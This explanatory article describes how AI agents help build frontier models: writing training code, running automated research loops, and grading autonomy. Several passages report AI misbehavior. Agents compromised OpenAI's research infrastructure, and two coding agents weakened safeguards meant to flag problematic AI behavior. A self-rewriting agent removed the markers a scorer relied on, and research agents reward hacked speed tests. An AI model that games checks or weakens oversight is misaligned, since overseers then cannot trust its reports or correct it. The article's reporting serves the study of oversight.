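# Automated AI research loops and the human decision to release a model

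## How a frontier model is made and what people decide along the way

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies build these models, and they now delegate much of the work to AI agents, which are existing models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Agents write training code, run experiments, produce training data and help test the successor, the next model the company trains. People at the company set the aims and decide whether to release the finished model to the public. Agents also produce much of the evidence these people rely on, so the value of the human decision depends on each earlier step.

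### From an idea to a released model

Researchers start by choosing what to try. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would reason better if its training text held more computer code and fewer web pages. Training a full-size model to find out would tie up a large share of the company's compute (time on the specialized chips that do the arithmetic). So the researcher trains two small models, one on the old mix of text and one on the new, and compares their scores. If the model trained on the new mix scores higher, the researcher tests the mix on a larger model, because a gain in a small model can shrink or vanish in a big one.

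OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers work with agents, describes the remaining steps in making a model. Researchers write evaluations, which are tests that score a model, and build the software for trying ideas at scale. They catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training and merge the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up all the others.

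The core run begins with pretraining, in which the model reads an enormous body of text and predicts each next word or word fragment. After every batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make its predictions slightly better. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* noted in 2023 that models pick up sophisticated abilities from this process alone. It put the total development cost of the best models at tens of millions of pounds and expected that to rise soon to hundreds of millions or even billions. Someone has to approve that spending, and a fault in the data may not show until much of the money is gone.

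Post-training then turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and completes tasks. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes behavior that scores well more likely.

People can stop the process midway, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it relied on for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On August 7, early evidence that one model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions. Over the following week, the compute used for Astra-class models fell by another 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the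 freed compute, so the total in the training work that OpenAI analyzed hardly changed.

After training, staff test the new model, with a good deal of help from other models. They check what it can do, where it fails and whether it could help someone break into a network or build a weapon. The company summarizes the results in a system card, a report on tests and risks that it publishes with the model.

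Companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them to the public, according to *When AI Builds AI*, the January 2026 report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). This internal use happens on a large scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026.

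In the last step, people at the company decide whether to release the model outside it, under a safety framework (the company's published rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards). Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, find that senior staff such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make these decisions. They also point out that the reports accompanying a release cover one model, so outsiders can't learn from them how the company organizes its research or how much of it agents now do.

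### Six phases of research work

Those stages follow the life of a model, but they describe researchers' daily work less well, because somebody writes experiment code at nearly every stage. The research group Epoch AI ran into this problem when it tried to list the tasks of AI research. Economists who study automation usually turn to O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but its entry for computer research scientists starts with analyzing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could mean almost anything. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore offers a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six phases. Epoch decided against sorting the tasks by pretraining and post-training, partly because real training is much messier than those two terms suggest.

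The table gives an everyday example of each phase and shows what people still decide in it, according to OpenAI and to Pistillo and colleagues.

| Phase | Everyday example | Where a person decides today |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing which experiment to run next | People set the priorities and commit the large compute budgets |
| Design | Planning a fair comparison of two mixes of training text | Agents propose some ideas; people judge which to pursue |
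| Build | Writing the code for that comparison | Agents write most of the code; people set the task and correct course |
| Run | Watching a training run and restoring it after a fault | Agents do more and more of the watching; people decide whether to scale up or pause |
| Analyze | Working out why one mix scored higher | Agents process the results; people judge which to act on |
| Communicate | Writing a memo on the findings | Agents can draft it; people make the decision it feeds into |

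OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents into these categories. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text agents produced. This is weak evidence that people make the decisions and agents carry them out, because a plan takes far fewer words than a program. Agents could contribute substantially to planning without producing much more planning text.

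Pistillo and colleagues distinguish direction-setting, which is choosing the questions and experiments, from authorization, which is approving steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run, a release, or a cut in the oversight of agents. They note that Epoch AI's list includes research decisions, such as what goes into the main model, but leaves out safety decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. A company could therefore hand over safety decisions without this showing up in the six phases.

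### The loop, and three things people call by its name

Once a model is built, it can do some of the work of making the next one. The *Technical primer* published on November 30, 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies and tests advanced AI, describes a potential feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research and the research yields more capable AI. In the example of the training text, today's model writes the code for comparing the mixes, and the winning mix is used to train its successor. If the successor writes better code, or spots a fault that the older model would have missed, the model after that benefits too.

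Each round can contain a much smaller cycle called an automated research loop, in which an agent repeatedly proposes a change, runs it, scores it and uses the score to choose the next change. This can make a piece of training software much faster without making the agent any better at research, so a company may run many such loops while the larger cycle, from one model to its successor, runs only once.

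People use overlapping terms for how much of AI research has been automated. In the mildest case, assistance, a researcher might ask a model to explain an error message and do the rest alone. In partial automation, a person hands over a whole task, such as running a comparison and reporting the result, but still decides what to compare and what to do about the result. Much of the current work at the leading companies looks like this. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments that people direct. The broad term AI R&D (research and development) automation covers both cases. CSET applies it to any use of AI that accelerates AI research.

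Recursive self-improvement is the full automation of AI development, in which AI systems design and build their own successors without human help. AISI uses the term this way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it similarly and adds, "We are not there yet".

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for limited human direction but also requires that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. A rising share of AI labor does not meet that condition by itself, because agents could write all of a company's code while each new model was no better at research than the last. Wen's survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but it finds no reliably accelerating self-improvement so far.

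Whether people are out of the process and whether the process compounds are separate questions. On the second, the experts at CSET's workshop did not agree on whether AI progress is more likely to speed up or level off. They doubted that new data would settle the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

### Grading autonomy

Several groups have drawn up scales for the range between AI assistance and full autonomy. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5. At level 2, the AI assists while a human mostly directs the work. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the output. At 5, it works end to end with little or no human involvement. Anthropic has applied this scale to its own AI research and development. By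 its figures, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, its model Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and Claude was fully autonomous in none of the categories Anthropic measured.

Averages like these can hide a closed loop. Pistillo and colleagues argue that agents might already lead every task in one line of research while people stay involved in most of the others, and the company-wide figure would not show it. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a smaller model, nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of task on a five-level scale. The levels they settled on ranged from 2 to 4 depending on the task, so no single number described that whole workflow either.

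Another scheme, from China, grades AI by what it may change. In September 2026 thirty-five researchers, some from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap titled "The Last AI Built by Humans". The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the roadmap's five levels. At Level 1 the AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2 it finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix them. At Levels 3 and 4 it decides what it learns next and how it adapts once in use, and at Level 5 it can redesign the improvement process itself. The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels and placed 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% at Level 5. These are shares of papers, so they are weak evidence of how common or effective such systems are inside companies.

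Even at Level 5, the highest level of the Chinese scheme, people may set the objectives, protect the tests, grant access to resources and veto a release. An AI system can therefore do research autonomously without having authority over release, and a company could truthfully report a human veto over a model that no human had much part in making.

### From Good's argument to the research intern

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965. A machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, a line that *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) quotes. Repeated improvement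 leads to an explosion only if each machine gains ability faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea through Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI", which improves its own capacity to improve, to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2007, a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change helps. Practical work was more modest. In automated machine learning, or AutoML, a program tries many settings or layouts for a neural network and keeps whichever scores best, usually from options that people wrote down beforehand. Wen's survey relates today's self-improving systems to that work.

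Coding assistants came next, and at first they suggested a few lines at a time while a programmer worked. The researchers interviewed in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected engineering to be automated before idea generation. The evaluation group METR tracked the change by timing hired programmers on a set of tasks and checking which tasks a model could complete. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 (2019) could complete tasks that take a person about two seconds, and GPT-5 (2025) could complete tasks that take about three hours. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) names GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, as models that felt like a turning point, after which many harder coding problems became solvable. Over the following months, agents that work for hours at a time became part of researchers' daily work.

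In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first goal. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The goal for 2028 is a researcher that works "under human supervision", which still falls short of recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely.

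In the same report, OpenAI says people there still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. That description would also fit an executive who approves a release after reading an agent's summary of tests that other agents wrote and ran.

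## Agents that write and repair the training code

Most of the work that leads up to an executive's approval of a model runs on code, and agents now write and repair much of that code, working from goals that people set. Some programs load the training text, split the computation across thousands of chips, save copies of the partly trained model and restart the job when a chip fails. Others run the experiments and score the results. A fault in any of these programs can waste days of compute or invalidate a comparison without anyone noticing.

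### From a goal to a merged change

Anthropic gives an example from its own cluster, where a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, some text and little else. Claude went through the running jobs and tested environment settings, which programs read when they start, one at a time. It traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag, a setting that programmers turn on to get more information about a fault. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says the work would normally take two to three days.

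The method, an ordinary one, was to change one setting at a time and check whether the job still crashed. It suits an agent because a crash is a clear signal, but many faults in training code give no such signal. If a program silently drops a tenth of the training text, for example, the job still finishes and the model is only slightly worse.

When the task is to write something new, the agent works in a similar cycle. It reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program and its tests (short programs that check whether the code gives the expected results), reads the error messages and edits again. From 2023 to 2025, when they were working with chatbots, people at Anthropic did most of this themselves. Agents can now run the code and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic says people still set the goal but no longer need to specify how to reach it.

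SWE-bench tests this cycle on real software. A model gets an open-source codebase and a bug report, and has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. In two years, models' scores rose from the low single digits to close to the maximum. But engineers also want code that people can understand and build on later. Anthropic's staff don't fully agree on how well Claude's code meets this standard, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by the middle of 2026.

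Once the tests pass, the agent can propose its change for the codebase, the shared code that the company's jobs use. At Anthropic, another instance of Claude then checks the proposal for bugs, security flaws and other defects before the change can be merged into the codebase. A person may become involved only late in the process. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes one repair at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer could refuse, but unless they redid some of Claude's work, their decision depended on Claude's own account of it.

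### What the automated reviewer catches

Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the website where the public uses Claude. It found that reviewing every code change would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before they reached users.

Catching a third of those bugs is useful, because they had already got past whatever checks the company had at the time and past the engineers who wrote the code, whom Anthropic counts among the best in the world at building such systems. The other two thirds would still have gone through. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the reviewer raises a false alarm, which matters because engineers tend to stop reading warnings that are usually wrong.

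The figure may not hold for training code, for two reasons. First, incidents on a public website get noticed because something breaks and users complain, but a bug in training code may only make a model a little worse, and a retrospective test can't include bugs that nobody found. Second, engineers wrote the code behind those incidents, whereas Claude now writes most of the new code. A reviewer from the same family of models could plausibly share Claude's blind spots and so catch fewer of its mistakes than of a person's. Anthropic's test doesn't show whether this happens.

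Some harmful changes aren't bugs. In an incident report of October 20, 2026, OpenAI said that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*. A change like that could run without errors and pass every test, so a reviewer has to know what the safeguard is for to object to it.

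People still review code at Anthropic, but they have become the bottleneck because agents produce changes faster than anyone can read them. Some staff also describe losing track of their own work. One employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore".

### What lines of code measure

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged to production. The share was in the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code, which engineers often throw away. The 80% figure is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic's method of attributing lines to Claude is incomplete and some of the remaining lines were written by other programs rather than people.

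In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 through 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work for longer on their own.

The 80% figure is probably an undercount. If Claude wrote 80% of eight times the old volume, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. People are unlikely to be typing more code than before, and one employee reported in May that they had last written code about five months earlier. Much of the remaining 20% is probably machine-generated too.

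Writing eight times as much code doesn't make an engineer eight times as productive, and Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. One problem is that an agent may take thirty lines to do what a careful programmer would do in fifteen, and the longer version counts as twice the output. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff by the line, which removes one reason to pad code but doesn't stop agents from writing more than necessary.

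When AI makes code easier to produce, people also write code they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to write. In October 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that having AI write 90% of the code makes engineers less than twice as productive, rather than the ten times that the percentage might suggest. Its reason was that AI lets people "cheaply generate lots of very low value code". The guess is now over a year old and predates the models that made long tasks practical, so the number may be out of date even if the reasoning holds.

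Work that agents make easy can still be useful. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic lists it among the jobs that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so the company gained the value of the fixes, which may be large or small, but didn't free up four years of an engineer's time.

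Engineers also do work besides writing code, which limits how much agents can speed them up. Suppose that writing code takes half of an engineer's week and agents make that half eight times faster. The same week's work now takes a little over half a week (a half plus a sixteenth), so the engineer gets through about 1.8 times as much. Even if writing code took no time, the engineer could get through at most twice as much. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speedup of the whole.

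OpenAI's researchers may be producing much more code without a matching rise in experiments. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, LessWrong user Grendel1209 (2026) interpreted the company's November charts as showing about an eightfold rise in lines of code per contributor, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off. This is one forum user's interpretation, and it doesn't explain the plateau. OpenAI had reported in September that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, and that its supply of compute had also grown a lot. If compute limits the number of experiments, writing the code for them faster won't produce many more.

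### Counting the hours that agents work

OpenAI has also measured how long its agents run. By mid-August 2026, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In May, the agents' total was below the humans'. eWeek calculates that the August figure equals 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, including the time of subagents that other agents start. Several agents can run at once, so a researcher who runs four for a full workday uses four agent-workdays.

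This measures activity, so an agent that spends eight hours on a bug adds a full workday to the count whether or not it fixes the bug. The Rundown AI gives the October figure as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, which means that people are starting more agents and leaving them running longer. More than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once.

Spending is also a weak measure of how much work gets done. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and $2,400 a day in October. OpenAI attributes the recent increase to several causes, some of which, such as a switch to more expensive models, could raise spending without more work getting done.

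More modest evidence from September is in some ways more convincing. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. Researchers are also posting less in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they are posting more instead. If the agents' repairs didn't work, researchers would probably go back to asking people for help.

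### How often the agents succeed

Both companies measure results more directly by tracking how often an agent finishes its assigned task. At Anthropic, Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In these sessions, the engineer has no clear specification and may not know what the answer will look like, as with the crashing training jobs.

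Another Claude model graded the sessions, which allowed far more to be graded than people could read. It counted a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. This definition is fairly strict, since a single correction disqualifies a session, but it relies on the user to notice mistakes. If the user overlooks a bug, the session can count as a success, and the bug may not turn up until weeks later. The mix of work also changes from month to month, which Anthropic says can move the success rate in the short term.

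OpenAI sorts tasks by how long they would take a person. For its September report, it used an AI agent to mark each task as a success or a failure where the agent could find a definite outcome, and left the uncertain cases out of its charts. If the agent marked 40 tasks as successes, 40 as failures and 20 as uncertain, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Unclear outcomes may also be more common in the research work where success is hardest to define.

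In November OpenAI published a second report, *The jagged frontier*, which revised the method and counted only tasks that agents finished with no human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These rates can't be compared directly with those in the September report, which also counted successes in which someone stepped in. Such cases made up more than half of its successes on the longer tasks. Even in October, agents failed to finish most tasks in either group on their own, so people still had a good deal to do.

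The averages also combine kinds of work with very different success rates. EconoTimes reports that from August 1 to October 18, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers. A likely reason is that a training run produces a steady stream of numbers to watch, while serving code has to be correct and very fast on particular hardware, under loads that are hard to reproduce in a test. The gap matters for training too, because inference code generates the huge numbers of attempts that are graded in reinforcement learning.

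With differences this large, the overall rate can change even when no agent has improved. Suppose researchers hand over two monitoring tasks and eight tasks on serving code. At the rates above, agents would finish about 36% unaided. If the researchers learn from experience and hand over six monitoring tasks and four serving tasks the next month, the rate rises to 57% with the same agents. The rate can also fall while agents improve, because people who come to trust their agents give them harder work. OpenAI saw signs of this in its September data, where researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time. Grouping tasks by length corrects for some of this, but it still puts a four-hour monitoring task and a four-hour serving task in the same group. OpenAI cautions that its November figures don't isolate changes in what the agents can do.

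*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) says Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. AI also wrote most of the company's production code. Both can be true because the first figure counts changes that needed a human, while the second counts who wrote the code. If an agent writes 500 lines and an engineer tells it halfway through that it has misunderstood the problem, the AI has written all of the code but the change still needed a human. Anthropic's 80% also counts who wrote the lines. If Anthropic counted as Google DeepMind does, it might report something near 88%, or much less. The published figures therefore don't allow a ranking of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

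In September, Anthropic tried to measure human involvement more directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents and where the compute goes. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the underlying concern as a shift from AI that "collaborates" to AI that "leads" and makes the more consequential decisions. Through this exercise, Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the work in August. The index weights each task by the human working time it represents, so a long debugging job counts for more than a quick script, and it relies partly on ratings that Claude generated. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, and they could check such ratings against the work.

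### GPT-5.3-Codex and its own training

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's team had used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. This is possible because training is gradual. A partly trained model already works, so engineers can use a saved copy to work on the programs that train the next version.

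The model did much the same kind of work as Claude did with the debugging flag, except that it helped repair its own training. This is a feedback loop, since a better early version can save time on later ones. But an agent can find out why a training job crashed without helping decide what the model should learn, and OpenAI's claim was about debugging.

By November, some OpenAI researchers were saying in interviews for the company's report that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. For its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with the ideas they discussed.

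## Experiment loops that keep whatever raises a score

Once an agent can write training code and run it, a person no longer has to choose every change. The agent can try one idea after another and keep those that work, for as long as someone pays for the chips. Automated research loops follow roughly the same steps, whatever they are meant to improve:

1. People choose a metric (the number the agent should raise or lower) and a budget of time or money for each trial.
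2. The agent proposes a change to the best version so far.
3. It runs the changed version within the budget.
4. A scoring program, which the agent shouldn't be able to edit, measures the result.
5. If the score beats the previous best, the change stays. If not, the agent goes back to the earlier version.
6. The agent records what it tried and what happened.
7. It returns to step 2, until the money runs out or a person stops it.

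### Autoresearch

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) published autoresearch, a small program that does little more than follow these steps. It gives an agent the code for training a small language model on a single chip. The agent may edit the file that holds the model's design and training procedure, but not the file that prepares the data and measures the result. A person steers the research by writing the agent's instructions in plain English in a third file, without editing the code.

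Each trial trains a model for five minutes and then measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. The fixed time keeps trials comparable even when the agent changes the size of the model. It also means the agent looks for whatever works best in five minutes on that machine. A larger model that would predict better after a day of training may do worse after five minutes, because it gets through less text.

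At this pace the agent completes about a hundred trials in a night. One longer run, over about two days, included about 700 experiments and found about 20 useful changes, or one for every 35 attempts. Such a low success rate is workable because a failed trial takes only a few minutes on a chip. Some apparent improvements may be luck, since every extra trial is another chance of a lucky score.

Autoresearch follows a single line of changes, which makes it simple but can cause it to miss improvements. If two changes help only in combination, the agent will probably try one, see no gain and discard it. Other systems get around this by keeping more than one candidate at a time.

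### AlphaEvolve and its population of programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, keeps a population of programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies a starting program, instructions and an evaluator, a program that scores the results. The system picks earlier programs from its database and has a language model modify them. It then runs and scores the new versions and adds the best correct ones to the database. To stop one early success from crowding out the rest, it can let several groups of programs evolve separately, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

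AlphaEvolve can change any code that people give it, provided that a program can score the outcome. Google DeepMind (2025) used it on a matrix multiplication routine in the training of its Gemini models. The routine became 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. The routine probably took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so Amdahl's law again limited the overall gain. A 1% saving is still worthwhile when a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

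Google has since made AlphaEvolve a regular tool for designing its AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system also found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory. The search took two days, while similar work had previously taken people months. The company chose which successes to report and doesn't say how many searches found nothing.

In chip design, Google DeepMind checked that each circuit AlphaEvolve proposed still computed the right answers, so a fast but wrong circuit couldn't score well. Other uses may lack this protection, and with a weaker evaluator, AlphaEvolve can find false gains. For example, if an evaluator tests a multiplication routine only on small matrices, a routine that gives wrong answers on large ones can still score well.

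A team working on the safety of Gemini used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the search closed about half of the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best possible performance. The team advises others to make the scoring as robust as possible to intense optimization and to watch additional metrics that the system isn't trying to improve. If the target score rises while those metrics fall, the gain may not be real.

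### Agents that rewrite agents

A loop can also work on an agent's code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof for each change it makes to itself, which is rarely practical. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead tests each change on coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own program, including its tools and workflow, but not its underlying language model. It keeps earlier versions in an archive, so a good agent can descend from one that had looked mediocre. Its score on the SWE-bench problems used in the experiment rose from 20% to 50%.

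Some gains were false. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted versions that would stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the scoring program used to detect such claims.

The benchmark also measured only indirectly what the loop was supposed to improve. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that it used skill at fixing software as a proxy for skill at rewriting an agent. Their own system, AIDE², scores agents on AI research tasks instead. Srikanth and colleagues work at Weco AI, which sells research agents. Weco first announced the system on July 14, 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026).

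AIDE² has one loop inside another. In the inner loop, an agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model or solves a hard scheduling puzzle. It sees a public score as it works, and when its money runs out it hands in one solution. Weco then scores that solution on data the agent never saw. An agent's grade, written g(a), is the average of these hidden scores over all the tasks:

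g(a) = (hidden score on task 1 + … + hidden score on task T) / T

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the inner agent's code. The loop keeps the new version only if its grade beats the best so far. Every version gets the same budget for each task, so a higher grade can't come from a larger budget.

The outer agent could change the harness, which is the code that controls what a model reads, what it tries next and which result it submits. It couldn't change the models themselves, which were Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer loop and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash in the inner one. Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement, but it is much narrower than AI systems building their own successors.

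Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which raised the best grade. That grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two other complete runs produced only two and four accepted rewrites.

The rewrites mostly addressed ordinary problems. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and reread its entire history at each step. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made a typical prompt about fifty times shorter on two of the benchmarks and left more money for trials.

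Weco then tested the agents on four benchmarks it had not used to select them. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four. One of these benchmarks, weather forecasting, was unlike any of the selection tasks. On it, the final agent found the same family of improvements to a physics-based forecasting model in all three attempts, while the human-built agent found something comparable in at most one attempt.

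Srikanth and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the people who set the score did not intend. They asked agents to speed up small routines for graphics chips, then tested whether the speedup survived in real training programs. The starting agent reward hacked in 55% of cases, and the final one still did in 32%. Noqta reports Weco's July figures as 63% and 34%, so the size of the fall depends on the version of the test. The human-built agent's rate was 39% in the September paper. That is only about three more cases out of 38 than the final agent, a difference that could easily be chance.

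Weco also tested the more ambitious claim that a better research agent is better at improving research agents. It put an agent from the middle of the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. After three runs each, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The discovered agent seemed to reach that level in about half as many steps, but results varied so much between runs that Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive. They say more runs would cost too much.

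Even in a loop that works well, progress slows or stops once an agent has learned everything that a fixed evaluator can distinguish, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). If every good agent scores 100%, the scores don't show which of them to keep. Researchers at Cambridge, NVIDIA and Flower Labs have proposed a method for overcoming this limit.

### Anthropic's speed test

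Anthropic has run the same small loop with each new model since at least May 2025. Claude gets the code for training a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

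The rise from 3 to 52 is large, and an easier test can't explain it because the task stayed the same. The human figure is a less exact comparison because it is what a person achieves in a working day, and the same person might get well past 4 given a week.

A company also couldn't expect a 52-fold speedup on its main training run, because the test starts from code with much room for improvement, while engineers have already spent years making the production code fast. Google DeepMind's 1% saving on Gemini is a better guide to how much production code can still improve, though that result is from 2025 and newer models may find more.

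### A safety problem for nine agents

Speeding up a program is a narrow task, but Anthropic has also given a team of agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes this work in detail. The problem matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and the weak model stands in for the people.

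In the main experiment, a teacher model with about half a billion weights labeled training examples for a student model with about four billion. Each label predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and many were wrong. The agents had to find a way to train the student on these labels so that it predicted preferences more accurately than the teacher.

The task has a natural floor and ceiling. The floor is the teacher's own accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. The metric is the share of the gap between them that a method recovers:

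share recovered = (student's accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the teacher got 60% right and the ceiling was 80%, a student that got 75% right would have recovered three quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. Each had its own workspace, but they posted findings to a shared forum and could copy one another's code. They worked for a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees. Their best method recovered 97% of the gap.

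That comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also had about seven times as many hours, if the researchers worked eight hours a day. Still, going from 23% to 97% on an open problem is a large improvement, and each hour of agent work cost only about $22.

Many of the agents' ideas were easy to explain. In one, the agent used the strong model's internal representations to find similar examples, then checked whether the weak teacher had given them the same label. A label that differed from those of similar examples was probably wrong. The agent kept the half of the examples that scored best on this and related checks, trained the student on them and recovered 75% of the gap. Wen and colleagues say they had expected several of the successful approaches to fail.

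People posed the problem, built the scoring system and gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents mostly tried the same few approaches, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. In earlier trials, agents also did worse with more detailed instructions that made them follow a fixed sequence of planning, testing and training. Without a fixed sequence, they often ran a small experiment first to see whether an idea was worth pursuing.

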